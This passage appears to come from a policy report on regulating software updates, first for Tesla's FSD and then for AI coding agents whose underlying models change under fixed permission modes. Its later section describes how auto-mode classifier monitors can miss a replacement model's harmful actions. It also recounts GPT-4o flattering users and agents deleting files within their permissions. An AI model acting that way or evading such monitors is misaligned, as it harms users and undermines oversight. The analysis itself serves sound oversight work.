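The size of the change that can be detected depends on the number of events recorded. Detecting a doubling takes about 25 events on the old version, and detecting a 20 per cent rise takes about 430. If subscribers drove 740 million miles a month with FSD and every car ran the same software, it would take three months on each version to detect a doubling in deaths. A few hundred cars could reveal a doubling in dangerous takeovers within days.

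Real comparisons would need somewhat more data because events cluster. For example, one badly marked junction on a commuter's route can cause a takeover every morning.

Frequent events are a weak measure of safety when they have little to do with serious harm. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas. It cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). An update that halved such braking would make the cars more pleasant but might save few lives. It could even cause deaths if the software became slower to brake for real obstacles.

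For EA26002, a better measure might be how often FSD warns the driver at least several seconds before it loses sight of the road. Testers could measure this for each version in the same fog or glare, and it relates closely to the failure NHTSA is investigating. They would still have to find out how drivers respond to the warning.

### The driver is part of every figure

The crash rate of a Level 2 feature depends on both the software and the driver supervising it. A new version may make more mistakes than the last one without having more crashes, if drivers distrust it and watch the road closely.

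Topka (2025), head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Tesla about public statements that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that another would have fewer "nags", or reminders to pay attention. If crashes rose after such an update, the crash rate alone would not show whether the software or the looser supervision was responsible.

Drivers also choose when to use FSD. If someone switches it off in fog, those difficult miles count as manual driving, which makes FSD look safer. If a new version makes the same driver confident enough to leave it on, the new version's crash rate may be higher than the old one's even though it handles fog better.

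Safety figures also depend on which crashes are counted. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla's safety statistics include a crash only if FSD was on at impact or in the five seconds before it. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, the crash counts under NHTSA's rule but not under Tesla's.

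Citing a news investigation, the senators also wrote that Tesla had compared its own cars' airbag-deployment crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category. They wrote that it had also compared its fairly new cars with a much older national fleet. Both choices make FSD look better. They distort a comparison between two FSD versions less, provided that Tesla counts crashes the same way for both, but the five-second rule could still make that comparison misleading if drivers take over earlier with one version than with the other.

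Tesla could run a fairer test because it already releases software in stages. It could choose at random which cars get a new version first and compare them with the remaining cars over the same weeks. The drivers, roads and weather would then be similar on average. Letting the keenest owners go first would bias the comparison, because they may drive differently from everyone else. A random test would measure how well people drive with each version, which is what matters for safety on the road, but it would not show how much of the result was due to the software.

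### What the public crash records leave out

US carmakers must report certain crashes that involve a Level 2 feature, including any in which someone dies or goes to hospital, or an airbag deploys. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company may ask the agency to keep three parts of the report confidential: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within the feature's operating conditions, and the crash narrative. NHTSA treats the rest as public, tells companies to keep their requests narrow, and does not promise to accept them.

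To compare versions, an outsider would need those three parts most. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts them. Consumer Reports also objects to the rule in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, arguing that it lets companies hide potentially critical details.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, a 2020 Model 3 with driver assistance engaged stopped in a live motorway lane, other vehicles hit it, and its driver died. Tesla redacted all three fields in both reports, so the public cannot tell whether the cars had the same software with the same fault, or different software and nothing in common but the outcome. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill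 and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths from similarly redacted records.

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing information. Tesla opposed its release, arguing that competitors could use it to work out how effective each version was and perhaps how many crashes it had been in, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. Safety researchers would want to work out the same things.

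A federal judge largely agreed with Tesla in 2026. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge found releasing the narratives and the hardware and software versions would cause competitive harm. NHTSA had not shown that releasing the operating-conditions field would cause such harm. That field could help the public see whether crashes happen where Tesla intends people to use the feature, but not whether one version is worse than another.

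Crash reports can also arrive late. In October 2025, NHTSA began an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after finding many reports submitted several months or more after the crashes (*NHTSA's Information Request ID AQ25002-01 (2025)*). By the time such a report arrives, Tesla may have updated the car's software several times, and a warning about the old version would come too late to help the people who were using it.

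NHTSA can read the fields that Tesla redacts, but in EA26002 it still had to ask for the exact FSD version and firmware in each crash. Its reporting order does not require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far people drive them. The public therefore has neither the versions nor the mileage, and NHTSA has to open an investigation to ask for the mileage. Only Tesla is likely to have both, and Tesla says that even its records do not identify every relevant crash in the same way.

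## How do countries that approve vehicles before sale handle later updates?

Type approval covers a particular specification of a vehicle or feature. A maker that later changes the software is usually the first to decide whether the approval still applies.

### What UN Regulation 156 asks of the maker

UN Regulation 156 sets rules for vehicle software updates, and the European Union has made it a requirement for type approval. Under the regulation, an authority audits how the maker handles updates but does not examine each one. The regulation also covers updates made by cable in a workshop, according to itemis, a software company.

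The maker first sets up a software update management system, a set of procedures and records for planning, checking and sending out updates. It declares to the authority that the necessary processes "are installed and will be maintained". If the system passes an audit, the authority issues a certificate with an expiry date.

UNECE requires the maker to assess the effect of each update on anything an authority has approved. The maker has to consider whether entries in the approval file need to change, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether any change to the car's functions affects its approval. It must also record the update's purpose, the systems the update may affect, whether the maker asked an authority to approve it, and confirmation that it passed the maker's own checks.

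Suppose an approved motorway feature warns drivers four seconds after they look away, and the maker wants to change this to six. The test results on file are for a car that warns sooner, so they don't cover the updated version. The maker has to ask the authority, which may extend the approval to the new version, with or without further tests. If the update only corrects a spelling mistake in a menu, the maker can record that the approval is unaffected and release the update.

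Driving software based on neural networks is harder to assess because retraining may change how the car behaves in many situations at once, and there may be no single setting to compare with the approval file. A working paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, treats each retraining as a new system version that needs to be validated, verified and assessed again. That is sensible, but it could mean a lot of work for a company that retrains its network every few weeks.

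### A number for the approved software

The regulation also provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN, that links a car's software to its approval. The X stands for the regulation's number, so the RXSWIN for driver assistance under UN Regulation 171 is the R171SWIN. An inspector can read it through the car's standard diagnostic port. If the maker doesn't store the RXSWIN in the car, it must declare the relevant software versions to the authority.

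The maker has to change the RXSWIN when a software change leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval, but can keep it when the approval is unaffected. Two cars with the same RXSWIN may therefore be running different builds. The number helps an inspector check whether a car has approved software, but it would not be enough to compare crash rates between versions.

The details are still under discussion. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a document on the newer version of the regulation proposes that makers should no longer have to update their declaration every time a software version changes, on the grounds that they already declare the versions under each regulation that is subject to updates.

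### What a driver-assistance system must do after approval

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", which it equates with Level 2. It sets minimum requirements, including for driver monitoring, and imposes duties on the maker after approval.

The maker must notify the authority of every modification to the approved type. The authority can then extend the approval without tests, ask for tests first, or require a new approval. If the modification changes the documents but is unlikely to do appreciable harm, the authority can treat it as a "revision" and reissue the affected pages.

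The approved "type" covers only essential aspects, such as the system's characteristics and design. As under Regulation 156, the maker has to judge whether a small software change affects one of these.

The maker must also report serious crashes as soon as practical. These are crashes in which someone needs medical help or an airbag or similar device deploys, and in which the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds. Two US senators criticised the same five-second limit in Tesla's safety statistics. After the first report, the maker investigates whether the system was involved. If it was probably a cause, the maker must tell the authority what it intends to change, and if a remedy is necessary, the authority informs its counterparts in other countries.

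At least once a year, the maker reports how many cars have the system, how far they have driven with it active, and how often it switched itself off because of a failure or because it had reached its limits. If the system changed significantly during the year, the report must "differentiate the changes of the system". This goes further than NHTSA, which did not ask for totals by FSD version when it requested Tesla's mileage. But the maker may have some room to decide which changes are significant, and the reporting rules do not require anyone to publish the figures.

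### The Dutch approval of FSD Supervised

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the EU to approve FSD (Supervised). Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately.

Tesla needed an exemption for FSD under Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which allows new technology that is incompatible with current requirements. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those requirements demand, according to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency. Traficom said the two main differences from the current rules were that FSD does not require the driver's continuous physical participation and that it can adapt its speed to other traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. Tesla also needed exemptions because some rules are written for separate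 functions, whereas FSD works as a single system.

RDW warned that the American and European versions of FSD were not comparable because their software and functions differ. American crash figures, whether good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about the European version. A buyer could easily miss the difference because the two versions have nearly the same name.

RDW described its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June. The agency spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe. It compared data from test cars using FSD with data from recent Teslas without it, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

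That is far more outside testing than the public record shows for either of Tesla's 2023 recalls. But in Finland, Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials. If the same was true of most of the European test driving, the drivers were probably more attentive than ordinary customers, which would weaken the comparison.

RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, for the time being. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". RDW did not define a relevant incident or specify whether FSD was switched on for the whole distance. Even if FSD was on for all 24 million kilometres (about 15 million miles) and nobody died, the death rate could still be as high as 20 per 100 million miles, based on the calculation used earlier for deaths with a single version. That is about 18 times the US average for 2013.

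In late November, RDW said it had not needed to intervene over any relevant incident since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

### The November changes

The approved version of FSD let drivers set an offset of up to 50 per cent over the speed limit the car detected. On a 50 km/h road, the car could travel at up to 75 km/h. Traficom noted that the car would not always drive at the higher speed, because it kept adapting to the situation, but the setting did make deliberate speeding possible.

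RDW announced on 3 November that it had approved changes that Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The maximum offset above the speed limit fell from 50 to 10 per cent, which allows 55 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), reports that the offset now returns to zero each time the car starts and that other speed-related functions are off by default. The changes apply to cars with Hardware 4 and reach them over the air.

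The feature was also renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (2026) reported that Tesla had already adopted the name on its European websites in October, after years of criticism that Tesla oversold the system. RDW confirmed in a notice that it had assessed and approved the changes, and that the new name would appear on the car's display and in the manual.

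According to 凤凰网, RDW concluded that the changes would neither harm the system's operation or driving performance nor have unexpected effects. The original approval still applied under the same conditions, so RDW saw no need to amend it. RDW's short notice gives the decision but not this reasoning.

The reasoning makes sense for this update. RDW had already approved offsets from zero to 50 per cent, the new range lies within that one, and the new name does not affect how the car brakes. In the terms of Regulation 156, the old test results still cover the car.

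A smaller offset could leave the car driving too slowly when it misreads a speed limit, which was part of Tesla's justification for the large one. If the car misreads the limit on an 80 km/h road as 50, a 50 per cent offset lets it reach 75, but a 10 per cent offset holds it to 55 unless the driver intervenes. This might annoy or endanger the traffic behind it. Still, an attentive driver can easily correct the speed, and the benefit of less speeding seems likely to outweigh this drawback.

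The same reasoning would be much weaker for an update that retrained the driving network, because the car might behave in ways nobody had tested, even if the feature kept its name and speed cap.

Tesla first changed its speed offset in the US, as part of the February 2023 recall, after declaring a safety defect. It later asked RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, to approve a product change for Europe. RDW agreed, so European drivers got a safer setting without anyone having to decide whether the old one was defective.

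### Objections to the approval

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objected within a week of the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argued that the feature appeared to go beyond even the planned revision of Regulation 171. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative worried that the revision would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving by allowing more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car.

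By September, ETSC (2026) was arguing that the speed offset broke UN and EU rules, and it asked governments to reject two of FSD's speed functions. The text of Regulation 171 strongly supports this argument. A driver may choose a maximum speed above the limit, but when the car detects a new limit below that maximum, it must slow to the new limit. The regulation also forbids a "default offset", meaning a standing instruction to exceed whatever limit the car detects, and FSD's offset looked very much like one.

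The Article 39 procedure allows departures from the rules, so the offset might have been lawful if RDW's exemption covered it. Traficom did not mention the offset among the main departures it described. The November reset may be an attempt to deal with the problem, because an offset that the driver has to choose again on every trip is arguably no longer a default. But once chosen, the offset still applies to every new speed limit until the driver switches the car off, so a critic could still call it a default.

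ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* also objected that no public evidence supported RDW's claim that correct use of the system contributes to road safety, and it pointed to the two US investigations of FSD. RDW replied in its June explanation that it had tested the system extensively itself, but could not publish everything because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval. This answers the suggestion that RDW had simply trusted Tesla, but others still cannot check the result.

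RDW's own claim about the system also became more modest. When it explained the approval, RDW described FSD as "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring. In the June explanation, RDW described FSD as "at least as safe".

In the same month, researchers said that safety statistics Tesla had given RDW amounted to misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, accepted that people could doubt the figures but said they had played no part in RDW's assessment (Nieuws.nl, *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen*, 2026). RDW also denied having been misled (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since Tesla may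 have submitted poor statistics that RDW then ignored.

### The other member states

The Dutch approval is provisional. Other EU countries can recognise it for their own roads, and the European Commission can authorise it for the whole EU if the member states agree in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. EU-wide authorisation needs the support of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

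Several governments disliked the speed offset. Sweden's transport administration objected to it in a letter to the committee, according to Claims Journal (2026). Germany said it would support approval if Tesla renamed the feature and limited the offset to 10 per cent, 凤凰网 reports, and the November update made both changes. Estonia also worried about speeding but approved the feature because the driver remains responsible, according to Just Auto. Holding the driver responsible settles who is to blame for speeding but does little to prevent it.

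Finland took longer to decide. Besides speeding, Traficom was concerned about overtaking on winding two-way roads, and about whether a driver with their hands off the wheel could retake it quickly enough on a slippery surface. It recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, a week after the speed changes (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026). Ten EU countries had already approved the feature by then.

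Traficom had expected the EU vote in October, but the member states have still not voted. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), they may do so at the committee's meeting on 15 December. Italy has said it supports approval. With Germany also in favour, Tesla's chances look better than they did in the summer, but a country that recognises the feature at home does not have to vote for it across the EU. Estonia, for example, had not decided how to vote even after approving the feature.

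The vote matters beyond Tesla because the Commission, if it authorises the exemption, must then adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every maker could use the technology. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that a closed committee would in effect decide EU policy on hands-off driving by voting on one company's product. This objection to the procedure is fair regardless of FSD's merits.

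In November, RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, assessed the changes in a later update and informed the nine other countries that had adopted its approval. A single authority can respond faster than ten separate ones, but if it misjudges an update, the mistake can affect all ten countries.

### China

China combines approval before sale with recalls and a duty to file updates. In February 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a joint notice on intelligent connected vehicles that covers all three. A maker must file its over-the-air updates with the ministry. If an update changes technical parameters that the ministry has approved, the maker must deal with that change first. An update that adds automated driving at Level 3 or above requires permission.

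The notice also forbids makers from using updates to hide defects or avoid responsibility for them. A maker that uses an update to remove a safety defect must file a recall with the market regulator. NHTSA took a similar position in its 2021 letter to Tesla about the emergency-light update, but the Chinese authorities put theirs in a general notice instead of raising it with one company after an update had been released.

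China's counterpart to Regulation 156 is the mandatory standard GB 44496-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 156, it requires an update management system and a way to identify software.

In September 2025, the carmaker Xiaomi recalled 116,887 of its SU7 electric cars and fixed them with an over-the-air update. Their Level 2 highway feature might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle certain extreme situations, which increased the risk of a crash if the driver did not step in. Six months earlier, three people had died in Anhui province when an SU7 that had been using driver assistance hit a barrier near roadworks.

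The Chinese recall treated the missing ability as a defect even though the driver was supposed to be supervising. That duty to supervise was the main argument against a recall for Tesla's emergency-light update. It is therefore harder in China to call an update that adds a missing ability a mere improvement, though not every gap in a Level 2 feature is necessarily a defect there.

### Japan

Since November 2020, Japan has required permission for certain software modifications to cars already in use. The rule, Article 99-3 of the Road Transport Vehicle Act, covers automated-driving software and other vehicle programs. To send out such a modification, a company must apply to the transport ministry and show that it can manage updates properly and that the modified cars will meet the safety standards. A public testing agency examines the technical side.

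Japan's law uses a slightly different test from UN Regulation 156, which Japan also applies. Under the UN rule, the maker considers whether an update affects what the authority approved. Japan's law requires permission for modifications that could leave a car below the safety standards if the new program were unsuitable. On that wording, an update can need permission because of what might go wrong, even if the maker doesn't intend to change how well the car meets the standards. This is useful because updates can have unintended effects, such as the false braking caused by Tesla's October 2021 update. Ministry rules determine which modifications need permission, so not every small update does.

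| System | Who first assesses an ordinary update | When the maker needs approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The maker | Never |
| EU, under UN rules | The maker, using audited procedures | When the update affects an approved system |
| China | The maker, which must also file the update | When it changes approved parameters or adds Level 3 or higher |
| Japan | The maker | When an unsuitable program could put the car below safety standards |

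### Does prior approval work better?

With prior approval, the authority can test a feature before customers use it and block it if it is dangerous. Regulation 171 already banned default speed offsets when Tesla sought approval in Europe. In the US, NHTSA had to test cars already on the road and then negotiate a recall. NHTSA's published tests of the Autosteer remedy came after the update had reached most of the cars.

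The Dutch case is mixed evidence for this advantage. RDW examined FSD for more than 18 months and still approved an offset of 50 per cent. The cut to 10 per cent came almost seven months later, after other governments had objected and Germany had made the cut a condition of its vote. The need to persuade several authorities seems to have mattered at least as much as RDW's tests.

Prior approval delays new features. American drivers have used FSD Beta on city streets since October 2020, five and a half years before the Dutch approval. The delay deprived Europeans of a safety benefit if the feature prevents crashes, but spared them some harm if it causes them. The available crash figures don't show which, particularly because the American and European versions differ.

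Delay is more worrying when the update is a safety fix. Regulation 171 has no separate route for urgent modifications, so a correction that changes approved behaviour may have to wait for the authority, and possibly for tests, while drivers go on using the faulty version. Some fixes should avoid this delay. In 2021, Tesla dealt with the false braking partly by returning cars to the previous software, and a maker that restores an approved version presumably doesn't need a new approval. A fix for how a car handles yellow lights is a harder case, because it would make the car drive in a way the authority had never seen.

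The wait for approval may also affect how makers describe their updates. A European maker can release an update sooner if it concludes that the update doesn't affect the vehicle's approval, much as an American maker avoids a recall if it calls a repair an improvement. Regulation 156 limits this temptation by requiring the maker to record its assessment, which an authority can later inspect. But an inspector would need test results to verify a claim that a retrained network hasn't affected the approval, and the maker produces most of those results.

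Authorities could reduce that dependence by running their own tests on a sample of the updates that makers classed as minor. This would not require holding up every release, and the chance of a check would give makers a reason to classify updates honestly. The monthly reports RDW gets from Tesla might help it choose which versions to test, if they give separate figures for each version.

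## What happens when the model behind an AI agent is replaced and the permission mode stays the same?

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub regularly change the models behind their coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. In Claude Code and Codex, users can save a default permission mode, which normally stays in force when the model changes.

### What the modes allow

Anthropic lists six permission modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. "Accept edits" mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without asking, and run a few common file commands there, including the one that deletes files. In plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan. A mode for unattended jobs blocks any action that would have needed a prompt,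 and "bypass permissions" removes almost all the checks.

In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, decides whether to allow actions instead of the user. Among many other actions, it blocks deployments to live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage, and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. By default, it lets the agent install software that the project already lists and upload changes to the project's shared repository, including the main branch. Most reading and editing inside the project folder skips the classifier. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

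OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits what the agent's commands can reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask for approval. In the usual preset, Codex may edit files and run commands in the project folder but must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Users can also choose a read-only setting, or full access with no sandbox and no prompts. They can have a reviewer agent answer approval requests for them. The reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, so whatever Codex does inside the sandbox gets no extra check. The ChatGPT desktop app has similar choices called "Ask for approval", "Auto-review" and "Full access".

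### Which model does the work

Claude Code users who never choose a model get the default for their type of account. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the default on the Max plan changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in version 2.1.219 of Claude Code, and to Opus 5.5 in version 2.1.280. Version 2.1.280 also changed the default on the Pro plan from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5.5, which is from a different family of models.

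A user can instead choose an alias, a name that the provider can point to a different model. The alias "opus" went through the same model changes as the Max default. An alias can also select different models for different users at the same time. In November 2026, "sonnet" meant Sonnet 5.5 for people connected directly to Anthropic but Sonnet 4.5 for people using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, so two colleagues with identical settings could be using models a generation apart.

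To keep one model, the user has to pin it by giving its full name, such as "claude-opus-5-5". A pinned version usually lasts until the provider retires it, but occasionally it is replaced sooner. Some users had Fable 5 saved by its full name because they had picked it from a menu. When they first ran version 2.1.257, Claude Code changed the saved name to the alias "fable", which now meant Fable 5.1. It displayed "(auto-updated)" once, beside the model's name at startup. Claude Code did not change full names set by a project or an administrator.

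Administrators had a similar problem. A company that put "claude-opus-5" on its list of permitted models also permitted Opus 5.5, because the entry matches later models whose names begin the same way. Version 2.1.283 added a setting that makes each entry match only the listed version.

Codex users who don't specify a model get one that OpenAI recommends. That default can change when the user updates the program. In version 0.81.0 of the command-line tool, OpenAI made GPT-5.2-Codex the default for users of its API, the interface through which other software calls a model. Even a model chosen by name could change. When OpenAI opened GPT-5-Codex to API users in September 2025, its *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) stated that the underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated".

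Users could not choose the model for tasks that Codex runs on OpenAI's servers. These cloud tasks used GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. An older version of OpenAI's *Codex Models* lists GPT-5.1-Codex for cloud tasks, when GPT-5.2-Codex was already available for work on the user's machine. By May 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex was the only recommended model that OpenAI marked as available for cloud tasks, and users still could not change the default.

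Copilot's Auto option selects the model, unlike Claude Code's permission mode of the same name. When GitHub (2025) made Auto generally available in the code editor VS Code, it chose among models based on their current availability. In May 2026, it began matching the model to the task as well (GitHub, *Auto model selection in VS Code now routes based on your task*, 2026). The command-line version followed in July (GitHub, *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task*, 2026). Users who had already selected Auto in VS Code before May got the new behaviour without doing anything.

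GitHub reported that its evaluations showed "no quality regression". That is reassuring about the code, but it doesn't show what the agent does while writing it. Two models can write equally good code while one deletes files more freely.

People on individual plans may also get what GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* calls "evaluation models", unless they turn them off. GitHub shows which model produced each response. It also gives paying users a 10 per cent discount on model costs for using Auto, so staying with a single model costs more.

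### Same permissions, different conduct

Within what the permission mode allows, the model determines which actions the agent takes, and how often.

Suppose a user has chosen "accept edits" and keeps the only copy of some notes in the project folder. That mode lets Claude Code delete them without asking, whichever model it is running. One model might leave unfamiliar files alone, while its replacement might delete them to get a clean result.

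The figures in this example are invented. If a model takes a harmful but permitted action once in 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one such action in a 200-step session is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^200, or about 2 per cent. If its replacement takes such an action once in 1,000 steps, the chance rises to about 18 per cent.

Suppose the user watched the old model for 20 sessions before choosing the looser mode, and saw no harmful actions in 4,000 steps. By the rule used earlier for deaths per mile, the user can rule out only rates above about one harmful action in 1,300 steps for the old model. That record isn't direct evidence about the new model, which would take about four harmful actions in the same number of steps. The user would almost certainly see harm by watching another 20 sessions, but people choose a looser mode largely so that they can stop watching.

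The length of a session matters as much as the error rate. A model that still errs only once in 10,000 steps, but works for 2,000 steps at a time, also has an 18 per cent chance of a harmful action per session. Newer models tend to take on longer jobs, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5-Codex had worked alone for more than seven hours in testing. But a longer session may get ten times as much done, in which case the risk per unit of work is unchanged.

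A better model lowers these figures. OpenAI tested its Astra model on difficult business tasks, such as handling confidential information, and found that unintended outcomes were 89 per cent less frequent than with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a replacement cut the hypothetical rate of one in 1,000 by the same proportion, the chance per session would fall from 18 per cent to about 2 per cent. Users who pin an old model to avoid surprises would miss that improvement.

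The formula assumes that each step is independent, but real mistakes probably cluster. An agent that has misunderstood a task may delete ten files in a row and then do nothing wrong for weeks. At the same average error rate, fewer sessions would go wrong, but those that did would be worse.

Auto mode complicates the calculation because it involves two models, the agent and the classifier. In another invented case, the agent attempts something harmful once in 1,000 steps and the classifier misses one attempt in ten, so harm gets through once in 10,000 steps. A more careful replacement attempts something harmful once in 2,000 steps, but in ways that the classifier misses half the time. Harm then gets through once in 4,000 steps, two and a half times as often as before. A developer that tested the new agent model without the classifier would have recorded an improvement, because harmful attempts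 fell by half.

Claude Code's own classifier requests normally go to Sonnet 5, whichever model is doing the work, so the working model and the classifier can change independently. Anthropic has also been moving the classifier's review onto its servers, which presumably lets it change the classifier without an update on the user's computer.

### When the mode changes as well

The permission mode can also change while keeping the same name. Anthropic has made auto mode stricter by adding to the list of things it blocks. Since version 2.1.257, for example, the classifier has by default stopped the agent from requesting the credentials that a cloud provider makes available to a machine.

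Claude Code's starting permission mode has become less strict. Until version 2.1.228, Claude Code started in Manual mode unless the user had chosen another mode. Auto mode then became the starting mode on most subscription plans, and from version 2.1.283 on every plan for people working in a terminal or in VS Code. Someone who had never changed the setting could go from approving most commands to approving very few. Claude Code shows a notice the first time this happens. If someone had saved another mode, Claude Code either keeps it or asks once whether they want to switch.

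A user who wants a fixed permission mode therefore has to set one, even if it is the mode they already have.

### Four cases of changed behaviour

An agent's behavior can change even when its model does not. Developers also control the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every task), the default effort (how much the model reasons before it acts), routing (which model or server receives a request), and serving (the hardware and software that run the model). The developers' accounts of four cases involve all of these.

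| Case | Product | What changed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Chat | The model | About four days |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Chat and agents | Routing and serving | About six weeks |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Agent | Default effort, handling of past reasoning, system prompt | About seven weeks, in three overlapping parts |
| Claude Fable 5, from June 2026 | Agent | Routing to a weaker model | Continuing, by design |

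On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and could encourage their anger or impulsive plans. Users soon complained. That Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its tests and small user trials of the update had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. ChatGPT was not working as a coding agent, so there was no permission mode to carry over. The case still shows that a developer can replace a widely used model under the same name and misjudge how differently it will behave.

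In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, with no change to the models. One fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The other faults disrupted how the software picked each word, and could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer.

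Users noticed the faults before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company wrote that it had struggled to distinguish the early complaints from normal variation in feedback. It published the postmortem on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort of its AI agent Claude Code from high to medium because the screen could appear frozen while the model was thinking, as reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The software-engineering site LeadDev reported that Anthropic later called this trade-off a mistake.

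On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that this made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". The bug also used up customers' allowances faster. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

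On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions. Combined with other changes to the prompt, the limit made Claude write worse code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

The complaints were hard to interpret because each change affected different people at different times. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems, either in its own use of the product or in its evaluations. On 23 April, it published an account of all three changes and reset every subscriber's usage limits. Seven months earlier, after the infrastructure faults, it had promised more sensitive evaluations. Those faults had a different kind of cause, so the second failure doesn't prove that the new evaluations were poor, but in both cases it was customers who detected the change.

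Anthropic reported bad code, forgetfulness and wasted allowances, but did not report that Claude Code had taken more harmful actions within its permissions. The case is good evidence that an agent's behavior can change for weeks while its name and permission mode stay the same, but only weak evidence that such a change is dangerous.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers that flag certain requests, mostly about cybersecurity and biology. These classifiers are separate from the one in auto mode. When they flag a request, Claude Code re-runs it on a weaker model. Before version 2.1.219, this was normally the default Opus model. Since then, flagged biology requests have gone to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

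Claude Code puts a notice in the transcript when it switches models, and users can choose to have it ask first. After a switch, though, the session stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. The switch can happen on the first request, before the user has typed anything unusual, because the agent also sends background information about the project. A folder of security software may be enough to trigger it.

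An agent can delegate parts of a task to subagents, which are further instances that work alongside it. Before version 2.1.318, Claude Code re-ran a subagent's flagged request on the weaker model even if the user had chosen to be asked first. Now the subagent stops with an error instead.

The replacement model also runs at the old model's effort setting. A session on Opus 5.5 at its default medium effort stays at medium when it falls back to Opus 4.8, which defaults to high. The user gets an older model that reasons less than it normally would. Anthropic describes no change to the permission mode when this happens.

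### What a pinned version holds fixed

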